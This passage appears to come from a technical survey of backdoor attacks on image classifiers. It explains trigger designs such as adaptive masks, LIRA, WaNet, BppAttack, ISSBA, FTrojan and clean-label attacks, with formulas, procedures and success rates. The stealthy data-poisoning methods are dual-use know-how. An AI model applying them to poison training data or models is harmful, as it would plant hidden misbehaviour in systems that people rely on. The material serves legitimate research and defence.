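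The two optimised patterns tested the assumptions more directly. For these, Yang and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker has no data, measured the covariance on all 50,000 training images and searched numerically for the pattern that maximised the original quadratic form. When red, green and blue had to change together, the search produced an irregular checkerboard that worked almost as well as the perfect one, which is good evidence that neighbour smoothness is a fair substitute for the real covariance. Without the colour restriction, the search could use low-variance combinations of colours, and the resulting trigger succeeded only 10.23% of the time. The search finds a local optimum, not necessarily the best pattern, but the failure is too large to dismiss for that reason. A trigger can be statistically unusual and still be hard for a network to learn, and much of the method's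 success depends on the colour restriction, which is not part of the Fisher criterion.

### What the derivation leaves out

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio they optimise is a proxy. It compares clean images with a hypothetical set in which every image carries the trigger, whereas the victim trains on a mixture with perhaps 20 triggered images in one class. The formula also omits the network, its training and the competition between the trigger and the natural features of the target class. The evidence that the checkerboard makes a good backdoor therefore comes only from the experiments, since the proof shows just that it maximises the ratio.

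The best pattern also depends on which pixels count as neighbours. If diagonal neighbours also tend to be similar, the checkerboard loses some of its advantage, because its diagonal neighbours are identical. The 4-by-4 grid has 24 direct pairs and 18 diagonal pairs. With horizontal stripes, 12 of the direct pairs and all the diagonal pairs differ, for a score of $48 + 72\eta$, where $\eta$ is the weight of a diagonal pair relative to a direct one. The checkerboard still scores 96, so stripes score higher than it when $\eta$ exceeds two thirds. On large images the threshold falls to one half. Yang and colleagues chose four neighbours partly to avoid having to set $\eta$.

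The formula also does not account for clipping, which weakens the pattern wherever pixels are already nearly black or white. Yang and colleagues show that the checkerboard remains the best pattern if clipping affects all pixels in the same way on average, but the exact answer depends on the images.

Finally, the derivation assumes that the trigger reaches the network intact. The checkerboard alternates single pixels, the finest detail an image can hold, and compression discards fine detail first. JPEG compression at quality 85 reduced the checkerboard's success rate to below 1% on both CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet classes.

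## Triggers computed from a model's decision boundary

The lattice, the stripes and the checkerboard are the same whichever network the attacker attacks. The adaptive mask, the other trigger in the 2018 study, depends on a trained model and on images of the source class. Liao and colleagues expected a network to learn a trigger more easily if the trigger already pushed images toward the target class. To compute such a trigger, they combined two methods for making adversarial examples. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that moves one image across a model's decision boundary, the border between images that get different labels. A universal adversarial perturbation merges many such changes into a single mask.

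### The smallest step across a boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a linear classifier that has two classes. It computes a score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ and chooses the class by the sign of the score, so the boundary is the flat surface where $f(x) = 0$. The shortest way to a flat surface is at a right angle to it, which is the direction of $w$. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is therefore

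$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w,$$

where $\|w\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $w$. Adding $r$ to the image changes the score by exactly $-f(x)$, which brings it to zero.

A deep network has curved boundaries, so DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current image, using the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel values as $w$. It takes the step, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. The method doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change, but the changes it finds are tiny. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, their average length was about 0.2% of the image's, with both measured as vectors.

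When there are more than two classes, DeepFool moves the input toward the nearest decision boundary, so the attacker can't choose which wrong label the model outputs. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) therefore lists DeepFool as an untargeted attack.

### One mask for many images

DeepFool needs a new calculation for every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) uses it to build a single mask that changes a model's label on most images. The program adds the current mask to an image and checks the label. If the label has not changed, DeepFool finds the smallest addition that would change it, and the program adds that to the mask. The program then shrinks the mask to fit a size limit and moves to the next image, going through the collection several times.

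The masks, each computed from 10,000 images with a maximum intensity change of 10, changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new ImageNet pictures on six networks. Even a mask computed from 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of new pictures. Most pictures received one of a few "dominant labels", which emerged from the calculation, so the method doesn't give enough control to an attacker who wants a specific error, such as a stop sign classified as a speed limit.

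### The adaptive mask, step by step

Liao and colleagues gained this control by fixing both classes. They computed the mask only from images of the source class $c$ and stepped only toward the target class $t$. For an image $x$ that already carries the current mask $v$, let

$$f = f_t(x+v) - f_c(x+v), \qquad w = \nabla f_t(x+v) - \nabla f_c(x+v),$$

where $f_t$ and $f_c$ are the model's scores for the two classes. The difference $f$ is negative as long as the model prefers the source class. The step toward the target class is

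$$\Delta v = \frac{|f|}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Start with a mask of zeros.
2. Add the mask to a source-class image. If the model already gives the target class, skip to the next image.
3. Otherwise, compute the extra change that would bring this image to the target boundary, repeating the linear step because the boundary is curved.
4. Add the extra change to the mask, then clip every entry of the mask to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.
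5. Continue with the next image, and go through the whole set again until a fixed number of passes is complete.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, with $f = -5$ and $w = (3, 4)$. Since $\|w\|_2^2 = 9 + 16 = 25$, the step is $\tfrac{5}{25}(3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8)$. It raises the score difference by $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$, exactly enough to reach the boundary. If each pixel can change by at most 0.7, clipping turns the mask into $(0.6, 0.7)$, and $f$ rises only to $-0.4$, short of the boundary.

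A second image has $w = (2, 0)$ and, before any mask, $f = -1.6$. The current mask raises its $f$ to $-0.4$. The extra step is $(0.2, 0)$, which brings the sum to $(0.8, 0.7)$, and clipping reduces this to $(0.7, 0.7)$. The second image's $f$ is now $-0.2$. The first image's $f$ has also risen, from $-0.4$ to $-0.1$, because moving the mask in this direction raises $f$ for both images. Both are now close to the target class but have not reached it.

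The algorithm printed in the 2018 paper gives the step as $|f| / \|w\|_2^2$ but does not multiply it by the vector $w$, so the step is a single number, 0.2 in the example. Adding that number to every pixel would brighten the whole image evenly and raise the score difference by only 1.4. The omission is probably a misprint, because the paper's picture of an adaptive mask shows both increases and decreases in intensity, which the printed formula could not produce, and the derivation in *DeepFool* includes the vector.

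The attacker needs a trained model to obtain the scores and gradients. Liao and colleagues used the victim's own model in the two update settings where the attacker knows it, and a surrogate in all the others. A mask computed on one network can also work on another, though less well. The attacker must also compute a new mask for each pair of classes, such as "no entry" and "ahead only", whereas the same lattice works for every pair.

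### Why the attacker still has to poison the data

If the mask already pushes images toward the target class, poisoning might be unnecessary. Liao and colleagues tested this by adding masks to test images of traffic signs and running them through a model with no backdoor. The figures are averages over five pairs of classes.

| Maximum intensity change | Images classified as the target class |
|---|---|
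| 10 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 28.38% |
| 30 | 74.68% |
| 40 | 90.76% |

Liao and colleagues used a mask strength of 10 in most of their attacks. At that strength, the mask almost never worked alone, but with poisoned training data it mostly succeeded more than 90% of the time. Poisoning therefore lets the attacker use a mask about a quarter as strong, which matters because Liao and colleagues considered a change of 40 too visible to be useful. They do not say whether they computed these masks on the model they tested or on a surrogate. If they used a surrogate, their results understate how well the mask works without poisoning.

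The 1.6% looks surprisingly low beside the 78% to 94% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported at the same maximum intensity change. Their task was easier because any wrong label counted as a success and ImageNet has many similar classes. Their images were also larger, and a mask with more pixels can change a network's score more under the same limit because many small changes add up.

The number of changed pixels also complicates the comparison between the adaptive mask and the lattice. At the same maximum intensity change, Liao and colleagues found the adaptive mask more effective and attributed this to its direction. But the lattice changes only a quarter of the pixels, while the adaptive mask can change all of them. In one setting, an adaptive mask with a maximum change of 6 worked about as well as a lattice with a change of 10. If that mask reached its limit at every pixel, its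 squared change averaged 36 per pixel, against 25 for the lattice. Some of the adaptive mask's advantage may therefore come from changing the image more, and comparing the two at the same maximum change does not separate this effect from the effect of direction.

### Triggers that excite one neuron

The adaptive mask acts on the model's final scores. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) instead designed a trigger that acts on a single neuron inside the network. They built on an earlier "trojaning" attack, whose triggers strongly activated chosen neurons but were easy to see. They added a penalty that keeps the trigger small.

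First, they looked at the weights between the network's last hidden layer and its output for the target class, and picked the neuron with the largest weight. The more active this neuron is, the higher the target class scores. They then started from random noise $\alpha_0$ and searched for a trigger $\alpha$ that minimises

$$\theta\, \| A(\alpha) - 10\, A(\alpha_0) \|_2 + \lambda\, \|\alpha\|_p .$$

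Here $A(\alpha)$ is the neuron's activity when the trigger is the network's input, so the first term pushes that activity toward ten times the level the noise caused. The second term penalises the trigger's size. The terms conflict because a larger trigger excites the neuron more easily. Li and colleagues therefore worked in two phases. They first raised the activity with little regard for size, then shrank the trigger while trying to preserve the activity.

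The value of $p$ determines what the trigger looks like. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and penalising it gives faint noise across the whole picture. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changed. Gradient descent can't minimise a count directly, so after each round of optimisation the program freezes the pixel that contributed least, until only the permitted number can still change.

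On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the L2 triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time at every strength tested. On traffic signs, their success rate passed 80% only when the L2 norm exceeded 9. The L0 triggers had higher success rates, and the network learned them within a few passes through the data, compared with more than ten for the L2 triggers. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.58 percentage points, with the largest drop for the L0 triggers on CIFAR-100.

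The L0 triggers change a few pixels strongly, which makes them easier for a network to detect and also easier for a person to see. Li and colleagues measured visibility with a similarity score called PASS, on which identical pictures score 1. On traffic signs, an L2 trigger of norm 10 scored 0.991, a five-pixel L0 trigger 0.961 and the original trojaning trigger 0.892.

This attacker needs more access than one who only supplies images. Li and colleagues describe a dishonest cloud service that holds a client's trained model, computes the trigger from its weights and retrains it with poisoned images. They argue that the service doesn't need the original training data because it can generate substitute images from the model. But in their experiments, they put triggers on images from the original training set, usually at a poisoning rate of 5%.

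### Training the trigger and the classifier together

Liao and colleagues and Li and colleagues both finish the trigger before the poisoned training starts. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, adjust the trigger and the classifier in the same training run. A second network, the generator, receives a picture $x$ and produces a faint pattern $g(x)$ for that picture alone. The classifier's weights $\theta$ minimise

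$$\sum_{x} \tfrac{1}{2} L(f_\theta(x),\, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} L(f_\theta(x + g(x)),\, t),$$

while the generator is trained to make the second loss as small as possible, with no entry of $g(x)$ larger than $\epsilon$. This is the ordinary backdoor objective with one difference: the trigger is no longer fixed. The classifier learns to respond to the generator's patterns, and the generator learns which patterns the classifier responds to.

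Updating both networks at every step made training unstable. The backdoor loss could fall to zero so quickly that the classifier stopped improving on clean pictures. Doan and colleagues therefore trained the classifier with a fixed version of the generator for a full pass through the data, then switched to an updated version. After 50 such rounds, they froze the generator and trained only the classifier.

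The attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, and clean accuracy matched that of ordinary models. Doan and colleagues also tried a harder version in which the trigger changes each image's label to the next class. On Tiny-ImageNet this worked 59% of the time, close to the model's clean accuracy of 58%. The classifier has to recognise a picture before it can give the next label, so its ordinary mistakes limit the attack.

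The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.005, which is about 1.3 on the scale of 0 to 255 if the inputs run from 0 to 1. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary Materials for LIRA*, report nearly the same success at 0.002. That limit is about half an intensity level on the same scale, so saving the picture in an ordinary image file would round most of the change away. At that limit, the attack works only if the attacker can pass fractional pixel values straight to the network.

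Doan and colleagues also tested the trigger on people, which is better evidence of invisibility than a similarity score. They explained the attack to 40 participants, showed them 25 traffic-sign pictures and the 25 triggered versions in random order, and asked which were genuine. Participants misjudged 60.8% of the triggered pictures and 40.0% of the clean ones. They called about 60% of the pictures genuine whether or not a trigger was present, so they could not tell the two apart. With a visible patch, participants were wrong only 7.4% of the time.

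LIRA's 100% success rate depends on the attacker having complete control of training. The attacker trains the classifier, keeps the trigger generator and gives the victim the finished model, as a dishonest supplier could. An attacker who can only add images to the training data cannot adjust the trigger while the victim trains the model, so LIRA's rate is not comparable with those of attacks that only poison data.

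### One trigger for each of a thousand classes

The triggers described so far either target one class or change labels by one fixed rule. A universal backdoor gives the attacker a separate trigger for every class, so the attacker can make the model assign any label to any image. Poisoning each class separately, with 120 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, would mean poisoning about a tenth of the dataset.

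In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the attack less demanding by designing the triggers together. They use a public pretrained classifier to give each class a 50-digit binary code, with similar codes for similar classes, and link classes whose codes differ in fewer than five places. A graph convolutional network, which passes information along these links, then produces all 1,000 triggers at once. Related classes receive related triggers, and poisoned images for one class help the victim's model learn the triggers of the classes linked to it.

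Training the trigger network involves two losses. One is the pretrained classifier's cross-entropy loss when the triggered picture should get the target label. The other keeps the trigger faint by means of the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, a standard measure of image quality:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{255}{\text{root-mean-square change per pixel value}}.$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. The loss is $\max(0,\, p - \text{PSNR})$, so it penalises a trigger only when the PSNR falls below a threshold $p$, usually 30 decibels.

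The attacker must be able to read the training dataset and change its images and labels, but needs no information about the victim's model. With two poisoned images per class, or 0.16% of the dataset, IU's average success rate across all 1,000 target classes was 72.0%. Univ, an earlier universal attack with visible triggers, reached 0.4% at the same poisoning rate. With eight images per class, or 0.62%, IU's success rate was 91.3%, or 93.8% in another of the paper's tables. The 91.3% result required almost four times as many poisoned images as the 0.16% rate given alongside it in the abstract. Clean accuracy stayed at about 69.7%, the same as without poisoning.

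The next table shows the trade-offs of the quality threshold at a poisoning rate of 0.62%. The second column is calculated from the PSNR that Lin and colleagues measured. SSIM measures how similar two pictures are in structure, so higher is better. LPIPS measures how much their features differ inside a neural network, so lower is better.

| Trigger | Typical change per pixel value | SSIM | LPIPS | Attack success rate | Success without links between classes |
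|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Univ (visible) | 27.6 | 0.824 | 0.297 | 92.9% | – |
| IU, threshold 26 | 12.2 | 0.694 | 0.414 | 93.1% | 83.9% |
| IU, threshold 28 | 9.4 | 0.785 | 0.319 | 92.0% | 62.6% |
| IU, threshold 30 | 8.1 | 0.895 | 0.280 | 91.3% | 15.13% |
| IU, threshold 32 | 6.1 | 0.897 | 0.235 | 83.4% | 1.7% |
| IU, threshold 34 | 5.0 | 0.906 | 0.191 | 82.0% | 1.1% |

The last column is the best evidence for the design. Strong triggers worked fairly well without the links, but at a threshold of 30 the success rate fell from 91.3% to 15.13%. The links matter most when each trigger is too faint for the model to learn from its own few examples.

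The evidence that IU's triggers are "imperceptible" is weaker. Lin and colleagues rely on example pictures and quality scores, with no test on viewers like the one for LIRA. The scores are also mixed. At thresholds of 26 and 28, IU has a better PSNR than Univ's visible triggers but worse SSIM and LPIPS scores. At 30, it scores better on all three, though only narrowly on LPIPS. By PSNR, even the 2018 lattice with a strength of 10 is fainter than IU's triggers, at about 34 decibels, and LIRA's changes correspond to at least 46.

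IU's success rate also varied between classes. At least 95% of triggered images reached the target label for 643 of the 1,000 classes, but for 45 classes fewer than half did. On CIFAR-10, where only ten classes can support one another, the success rate was 23.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.16% and 72.0% at 0.62%. The triggers transferred well from the pretrained ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network, with a success rate of 79.35% at the lowest poisoning rate. On a transformer, the success rate was only 5.1% at that poisoning rate, and it reached 75.37% only when the poisoning rate was raised to 0.62%.

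## Later ways to hide a trigger: warping, quantization, embedded codes and correct labels

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers hid triggers by warping the image slightly, reducing its number of colour levels, embedding a coded message in it or changing its frequency content, instead of adding a pattern designed in advance to the pixels. In a dirty-label attack, a reviewer can still notice the wrong label, so other researchers looked for ways to plant a backdoor while leaving every label correct.

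Each attack's realism depends on what the attacker controls. Guo and colleagues distinguish full control, where the attacker trains the model and hands it over, from partial control, where the attacker can interfere with only part of the process, such as the data.

### WaNet: bending the picture

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, used a warp as the trigger. The attacker lays a coarse grid of four by four points over the image and gives each point a random horizontal and vertical shift. If $R$ holds random numbers between −1 and 1, the shifts are

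$$P = s\,\frac{R}{\operatorname{mean}|R|},$$

so their average size is $s$, usually half a pixel. Smooth interpolation between the grid points then gives a shift for every pixel. To make the triggered image, a program takes each pixel's value from the shifted position in the original, and blends neighbouring pixels if that position falls between them. The attacker draws the random shifts once and applies the same warp to every image.

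The same warp changes the pixel values of each picture differently. It changes nothing in an evenly coloured patch of sky, but at an edge where values jump from 40 to 200, a half-pixel shift can turn either value into 120. That change of 80 is eight times the usual limit in the 2018 study, yet a viewer still sees an edge in almost the same place. Nguyen and Tran argue that people readily spot things that don't belong in a picture but are bad at noticing small geometric changes.

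At first, Nguyen and Tran warped 10% of the training images, gave them the target label and trained the network in the usual way. The backdoor worked, but a detector called Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest pattern that switches images to a given class, found a few scattered dots that had the same effect. The network had learned to recognise traces that blending during warping leaves in individual pixels, instead of the intended warp.

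To prevent this, Nguyen and Tran added "noise" images, which made up another 20% of the training data. They bent each one with the attacker's warp plus a random shift at every pixel, and kept its correct label. Since the noise images also contain blending traces, those traces no longer predict the target class, and the network has to learn the exact warp. On CIFAR-10, the final model classified 93.55% of noise images correctly, while the attacker's exact warp triggered the backdoor 99.55% of the time. Eight different random warps gave almost the same results.

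The warp also worked in photographs of a screen. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 triggered pictures and photographed them with a phone. The model classified 98% of the clean photographs correctly and assigned 96% of the triggered ones to the target class. A weaker warp or a coarser grid lowered the attack's success rate, because the network then treated the poisoned images as ordinary labelling mistakes.

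Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker fully controls training. However, the backdoor worked about as well in their test without noise images, which used ordinary training. This suggests that poisoned data would be enough to plant it. The noise images are there to help the backdoor avoid detection. They are correctly labelled pictures, so an attacker could in principle supply them as data too, but Nguyen and Tran did not test this.

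### BppAttack: fewer colour levels

An ordinary image file uses eight bits, or 256 levels, for each colour channel of a pixel. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, reduced this to five bits, or 32 levels. The trigger rounds every value $x$ to the nearest remaining level:

$$T(x) = \frac{255}{2^d-1}\,\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{x\,(2^d-1)}{255}\right), \qquad d = 5.$$

The remaining levels are about 8.2 apart, so rounding changes a value by at most about 4. For example, 100 becomes 99 and 120 becomes 123.

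Rounding alone can be visible where brightness changes gradually. A sky whose brightness rises smoothly from 95 to 110 turns into two flat bands at about 99 and 107. Dithering, an old printing and display technique, breaks up the bands by passing each pixel's rounding error to its neighbours. If rounding makes one pixel 3 levels too dark, the program brightens the pixels next to it by a total of 3 before rounding them. Pixels at the two levels are then finely mixed, and the eye sees their average.

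Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people are insensitive to small changes in colour depth. A computer can detect these changes by counting the distinct values in an image, and they suggest checking colour depth as a defence. They do not explain in detail what the network detects, but it is probably the fine grain that rounding and dithering leave in areas that would otherwise be smooth.

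A network has trouble learning such a small change through ordinary training, so Wang and colleagues also changed the training method. They used contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar internal features for images of the same class and different features for images of different classes. As counterexamples, they added adversarial examples that a model mistakes for the target class although they lack the trigger. Like WaNet's noise images, these teach the network to ignore small changes other than the intended one. Neural Cleanse detected a model trained without this step.

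With five bits, BppAttack succeeded on 99.8% to nearly 100% of triggered images across four datasets and reduced accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points. It still worked well with six bits, but its success rate fell at seven, where rounding changes a value by only about 1. The attack needs no extra network to generate the trigger, but the attacker must control the data, the training and the model. A dishonest model supplier could therefore carry it out, but the evidence does not show that someone who only contributes images could.

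### ISSBA: a message inside each image

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a method from steganography, the hiding of messages in other content. The attack, usually called ISSBA, hides a short string, such as the name of the target class, in every poisoned image.

The attacker trains two networks together. The encoder receives an image and the string and produces an altered image, and the decoder tries to read the string back from it. Their combined loss is

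$$2\,L_{\text{pixel}} + 1.5\,L_{\text{feature}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{critic}} + 1.5\,L_{\text{string}}.$$

The first two terms penalise differences from the original image, measured in pixel values and in the features of another neural network. The critic term penalises alterations that a separate network can detect, and the last term penalises errors in the recovered string. The encoder thus learns to embed the string where it causes little visible change. After training, the attacker uses the encoder to alter some of the victim's images and gives them the target label. The victim's network learns to associate signs of the string with that label.

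The string is the same in every image, but the noise that carries it depends on the picture, which matters for defences that look for one common pattern. Li and colleagues tested this dependence by computing the noise for one image and adding it to another. On ImageNet pictures, the success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3%. On photographs of faces, it fell only from 100% to 98.1%, so the triggers were nearly interchangeable even though they differed, perhaps because aligned faces resemble one another.

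This attack requires only poisoned data and no information about the victim's model. An encoder trained on ImageNet also worked on the face dataset, and vice versa, with success rates above 99%, so the attacker can train it without the victim's images. With 10% of the images poisoned, clean accuracy fell from 85.8% to 85.5% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and from 97.3% to 96.5% on faces. Poisoning 2% was enough for a success rate above 95% on both datasets.

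These poisoning rates are high relative to the size of a single class. The ImageNet subset had 100,000 training images, 500 per class, so poisoning 10% of them puts 10,000 images under one label, about 20 times as many as the class originally had. Even at 2%, the poisoned images in that class outnumber the genuine ones by about four to one. Counting the images per class would reveal the imbalance.

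The pixel changes are also sizable. On ImageNet, the largest change in an image averaged 83 out of 255, and the PSNR of 27.2 decibels corresponds to a typical change of 11 per pixel value, about twice that of the 2018 lattice at strength 10. Li and colleagues judged from examples that the images still look natural. They noted that a faintly blended white square had a much better PSNR, 45.8 decibels, but was obvious on dark backgrounds. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) applies the same approach of image-specific hidden messages to models inside phone apps.

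### FTrojan: changing frequency coefficients

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) expresses any block of an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to the finest detail. The amount of each pattern is called a coefficient. In *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) changed two of these coefficients.

The FTrojan attack first separates brightness from colour, because people are less sensitive to small changes in colour. It divides the two colour channels into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and applies the DCT to each block. It then changes one middle-frequency and one high-frequency coefficient by a fixed amount, usually 30 or 50, and converts the image back to red, green and blue. On small images the PSNR was 40.9 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2.3 per pixel value.

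Despite the detour through frequencies, the trigger amounts to a fixed mask. Wang and colleagues point out that the attacker can compute its pixel values once and add them to any image. The high-frequency part is even a familiar pattern. Counting rows $i$ and columns $j$ from zero, it is proportional to

$$(-1)^{i+j}\,\sin\frac{\pi(2i+1)}{64}\,\sin\frac{\pi(2j+1)}{64},$$

which is a checkerboard of single pixels that is strongest in the middle of the block and fades toward its edges. A small filter can learn it for the same reason that it can learn the lattice or the 2026 checkerboard.

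On CIFAR-10, a high-frequency trigger succeeded 99.94% of the time, but a low-frequency one succeeded only 13.72%. The low-frequency trigger probably did badly because photographs already contain many gradual changes, the same problem the brightness ramp had on traffic signs.

To use FTrojan, an attacker only needs to poison part of the training set. With 5% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images in all five datasets, and clean accuracy fell by 0.04 to 1.07 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.1% of the images was enough for a high success rate. A person may miss the trigger in the image, but *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) notes that it is visible in a plot of the image's frequencies.

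The table compares the four attacks. All the results are historical and come from small or medium-sized networks. Wang, Zhai and Ma measured the unpoisoned accuracy for WaNet.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Dataset | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy (unpoisoned model) | Is poisoned data enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, 2021 | 10%, plus 20% noise images | CIFAR-10 | 99.55% | 94.15% (94.88%) | Probably, but tested with full control |
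| BppAttack, 2022 | 2.5% to 30% tried | CIFAR-10 | 99.91% | 94.54% (94.88%) | No, the attacker changes the training method |
| ISSBA, 2020 | 10% | 200 ImageNet classes | 99.5% | 85.5% (85.8%) | Yes |
| FTrojan, 2021 | 5% | CIFAR-10 | 99.97% | 86.05% (87.12%) | Yes |

These experiments mostly used images that were not compressed after the trigger was added. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) found that compression disables many invisible triggers, including those used in clean-label attacks.

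### Why a wrong label gives the attack away

In one of the 2018 experiments, the source class was "no entry", a red disc with a white bar, and the target class was "ahead only", a blue disc with a white arrow. A reviewer who opens the "ahead only" folder will find red discs among the blue ones, however faint the mask is.

Reviewers can notice mislabelled poisoned images without looking through the whole dataset. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to check 50,000 others, of which 100 were poisoned and mislabelled. They ranked the images by loss, starting with those whose labels least matched the classifier's predictions. The first 300 contained about 20 poisoned images, whereas a random selection of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. The method missed most of the poisoned images, but finding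 20 plainly mislabelled pictures could be enough to expose the attack.

### Why correct labels make the attack harder

An attacker can avoid this problem by adding the trigger only to images of "ahead only" signs and leaving their labels unchanged. But then, as with the soft stripes, the network can fit the labels by using the white arrow instead of the trigger.

The loss function shows how large the difference is. If the network gives the labelled class a probability of $p$, the cross-entropy loss pushes that class's score upward with a force of $1-p$. For a "no entry" sign labelled "ahead only", $p$ might start at 0.01, so the force is 0.99. For a genuine "ahead only" sign with the trigger, $p$ might be 0.95, so the force is only 0.05. The mislabelled image therefore pushes the network about 20 times as hard to learn a feature that explains the label, and the trigger is the only such feature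 in the image.

Turner and colleagues confirmed the problem by restricting the BadNets attack to correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the target class's images, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, studied the problem mathematically. A clean-label training set contains no triggered images from other classes, so a low training loss does not by itself guarantee that the trigger will work on them. Yu and colleagues proved that it does work under certain conditions. Leaving out constants and a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, the share of triggered images that escape the target class is at most

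$$\lambda\left[\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\text{training loss} + C\right) + \gamma + \tau + \frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda}\right].$$

Here $\beta$ is the poisoned share of the target class, and $C$ measures how flexible the network is. The other three quantities describe the trigger.

- $\gamma$ is the confidence that a normally trained network still has in the target class when it sees target-class images with the trigger. It is small if the trigger disguises the natural features.
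- $\lambda$ measures how much the triggers differ between classes. It equals 1 if every image gets the same trigger.
- $\tau$ is small if the backdoored network responds to the trigger in much the same way whatever picture lies underneath.

The bound reflects the competition between trigger and class features, since a low $\gamma$ means that the class features no longer explain the label. It gets worse as the attacker poisons a smaller share of the class. The bound gives sufficient conditions for an attack to work, so an attack that violates them may still work.

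### Making the real features harder to use

Turner and colleagues had already weakened the natural features in experiments. They used two methods to make correctly labelled images hard for a network to classify, while a person would still agree with the label, and then added the trigger.

One uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The attacker finds the list $z_1$ that best reproduces a target-class image and the list $z_2$ that best reproduces an image from another class. The poisoned image is then

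$$x = G(\tau z_1 + (1-\tau) z_2),$$

where $G$ is the GAN and $\tau$ sets the mixture. With $\tau$ near 1, a frog still looks like a frog but has some features of, say, a horse.

The other way uses adversarial examples. The attacker takes an independently trained model and searches for a small change to the image that makes the model's loss on the correct label as large as possible:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x'),\, y).$$

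Such a change is normally used to fool a trained model, but here it makes the picture hard to learn from, so the victim's network relies more on the trigger.

Turner and colleagues also made the trigger, a three-by-three pattern in the corner, less conspicuous. They raised or lowered each pixel's value by a small amount, such as 16 or 32, instead of replacing the pixels with black and white. Many training programs randomly flip and crop images, so Turner and colleagues put a copy of the pattern in all four corners to ensure that some of it would always remain. At test time, the attacker can use the pattern at full strength if nobody is inspecting the images.

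Later tests suggest that the attack needs many poisoned images. In *HaS-Nets* (2020), the GAN version had a success rate of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, with 25% of the target class poisoned (1,250 images for CIFAR-10). The attack's weak results in Yang and colleagues' comparison also suggest this, though the set-ups differed. The idea also works with other triggers. When Wang, Yao and colleagues combined the adversarial changes with a stronger FTrojan trigger on CIFAR-10, the clean-label attack succeeded 97.69% of the time, but clean accuracy fell from 87.12% to 84.90%.

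### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

The poisoned images in these attacks still contain the trigger, so a careful reviewer might find it even though the labels are correct. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) leaves the trigger out of the poisoned images, which look like ordinary members of the target class. The trigger appears only at test time, as a visible patch covering less than 2% of the picture.

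The attack takes advantage of the way people reuse pretrained models. A victim often keeps most of such a model unchanged and trains only its last layer, which classifies images by their internal features. The attacker pastes the patch onto a source-class image to get $\tilde{s}$, then looks for an image $z$ that looks like a target-class image $t$ but has the same features as $\tilde{s}$:

$$\min_z \|f(z) - f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|z - t\|_\infty < \epsilon.$$

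Here $f$ gives the features just before the last layer, and the maximum intensity change $\epsilon$ was 16. When the victim trains the last layer on data that includes these images, it learns to assign their region of feature space to the target class. Source-class images with the patch fall into the same region, so the model assigns them to the target class too.

One such image would work only for one source image and one patch position. Saha and colleagues therefore optimised 100 poisoned images together to cover many of both. In every round, they pasted the patch at random positions on new source images, paired each with the poisoned image closest to it in feature space, and reduced the distance between the two.

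They tested the attack on models that distinguish only two ImageNet classes. They added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones in the target class, so 11% of that class was poisoned. Clean accuracy averaged 98.2% over ten pairs of classes, compared with 99.3% without poisoning. In one of their main examples, accuracy on unseen source images with the patch fell from 98% to 40%. Since there were only two classes, the model classified about 60% of these images as the target class.

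This success rate is lower than those of the dirty-label attacks, and the attacker must know which pretrained model the victim uses. Saha and colleagues accept a visible patch at test time because they think ease of use matters more than invisibility then. An attacker can stick a patch on an object, but the 2018 masks change every pixel of an image, so using them requires altering the digital file.

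The attack also depends on the features staying the same. If the victim trains the whole network from scratch, the features change during training, and images that started close together may not stay close. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the earlier attack is ineffective in that case and proposes one that matches gradients instead of features.

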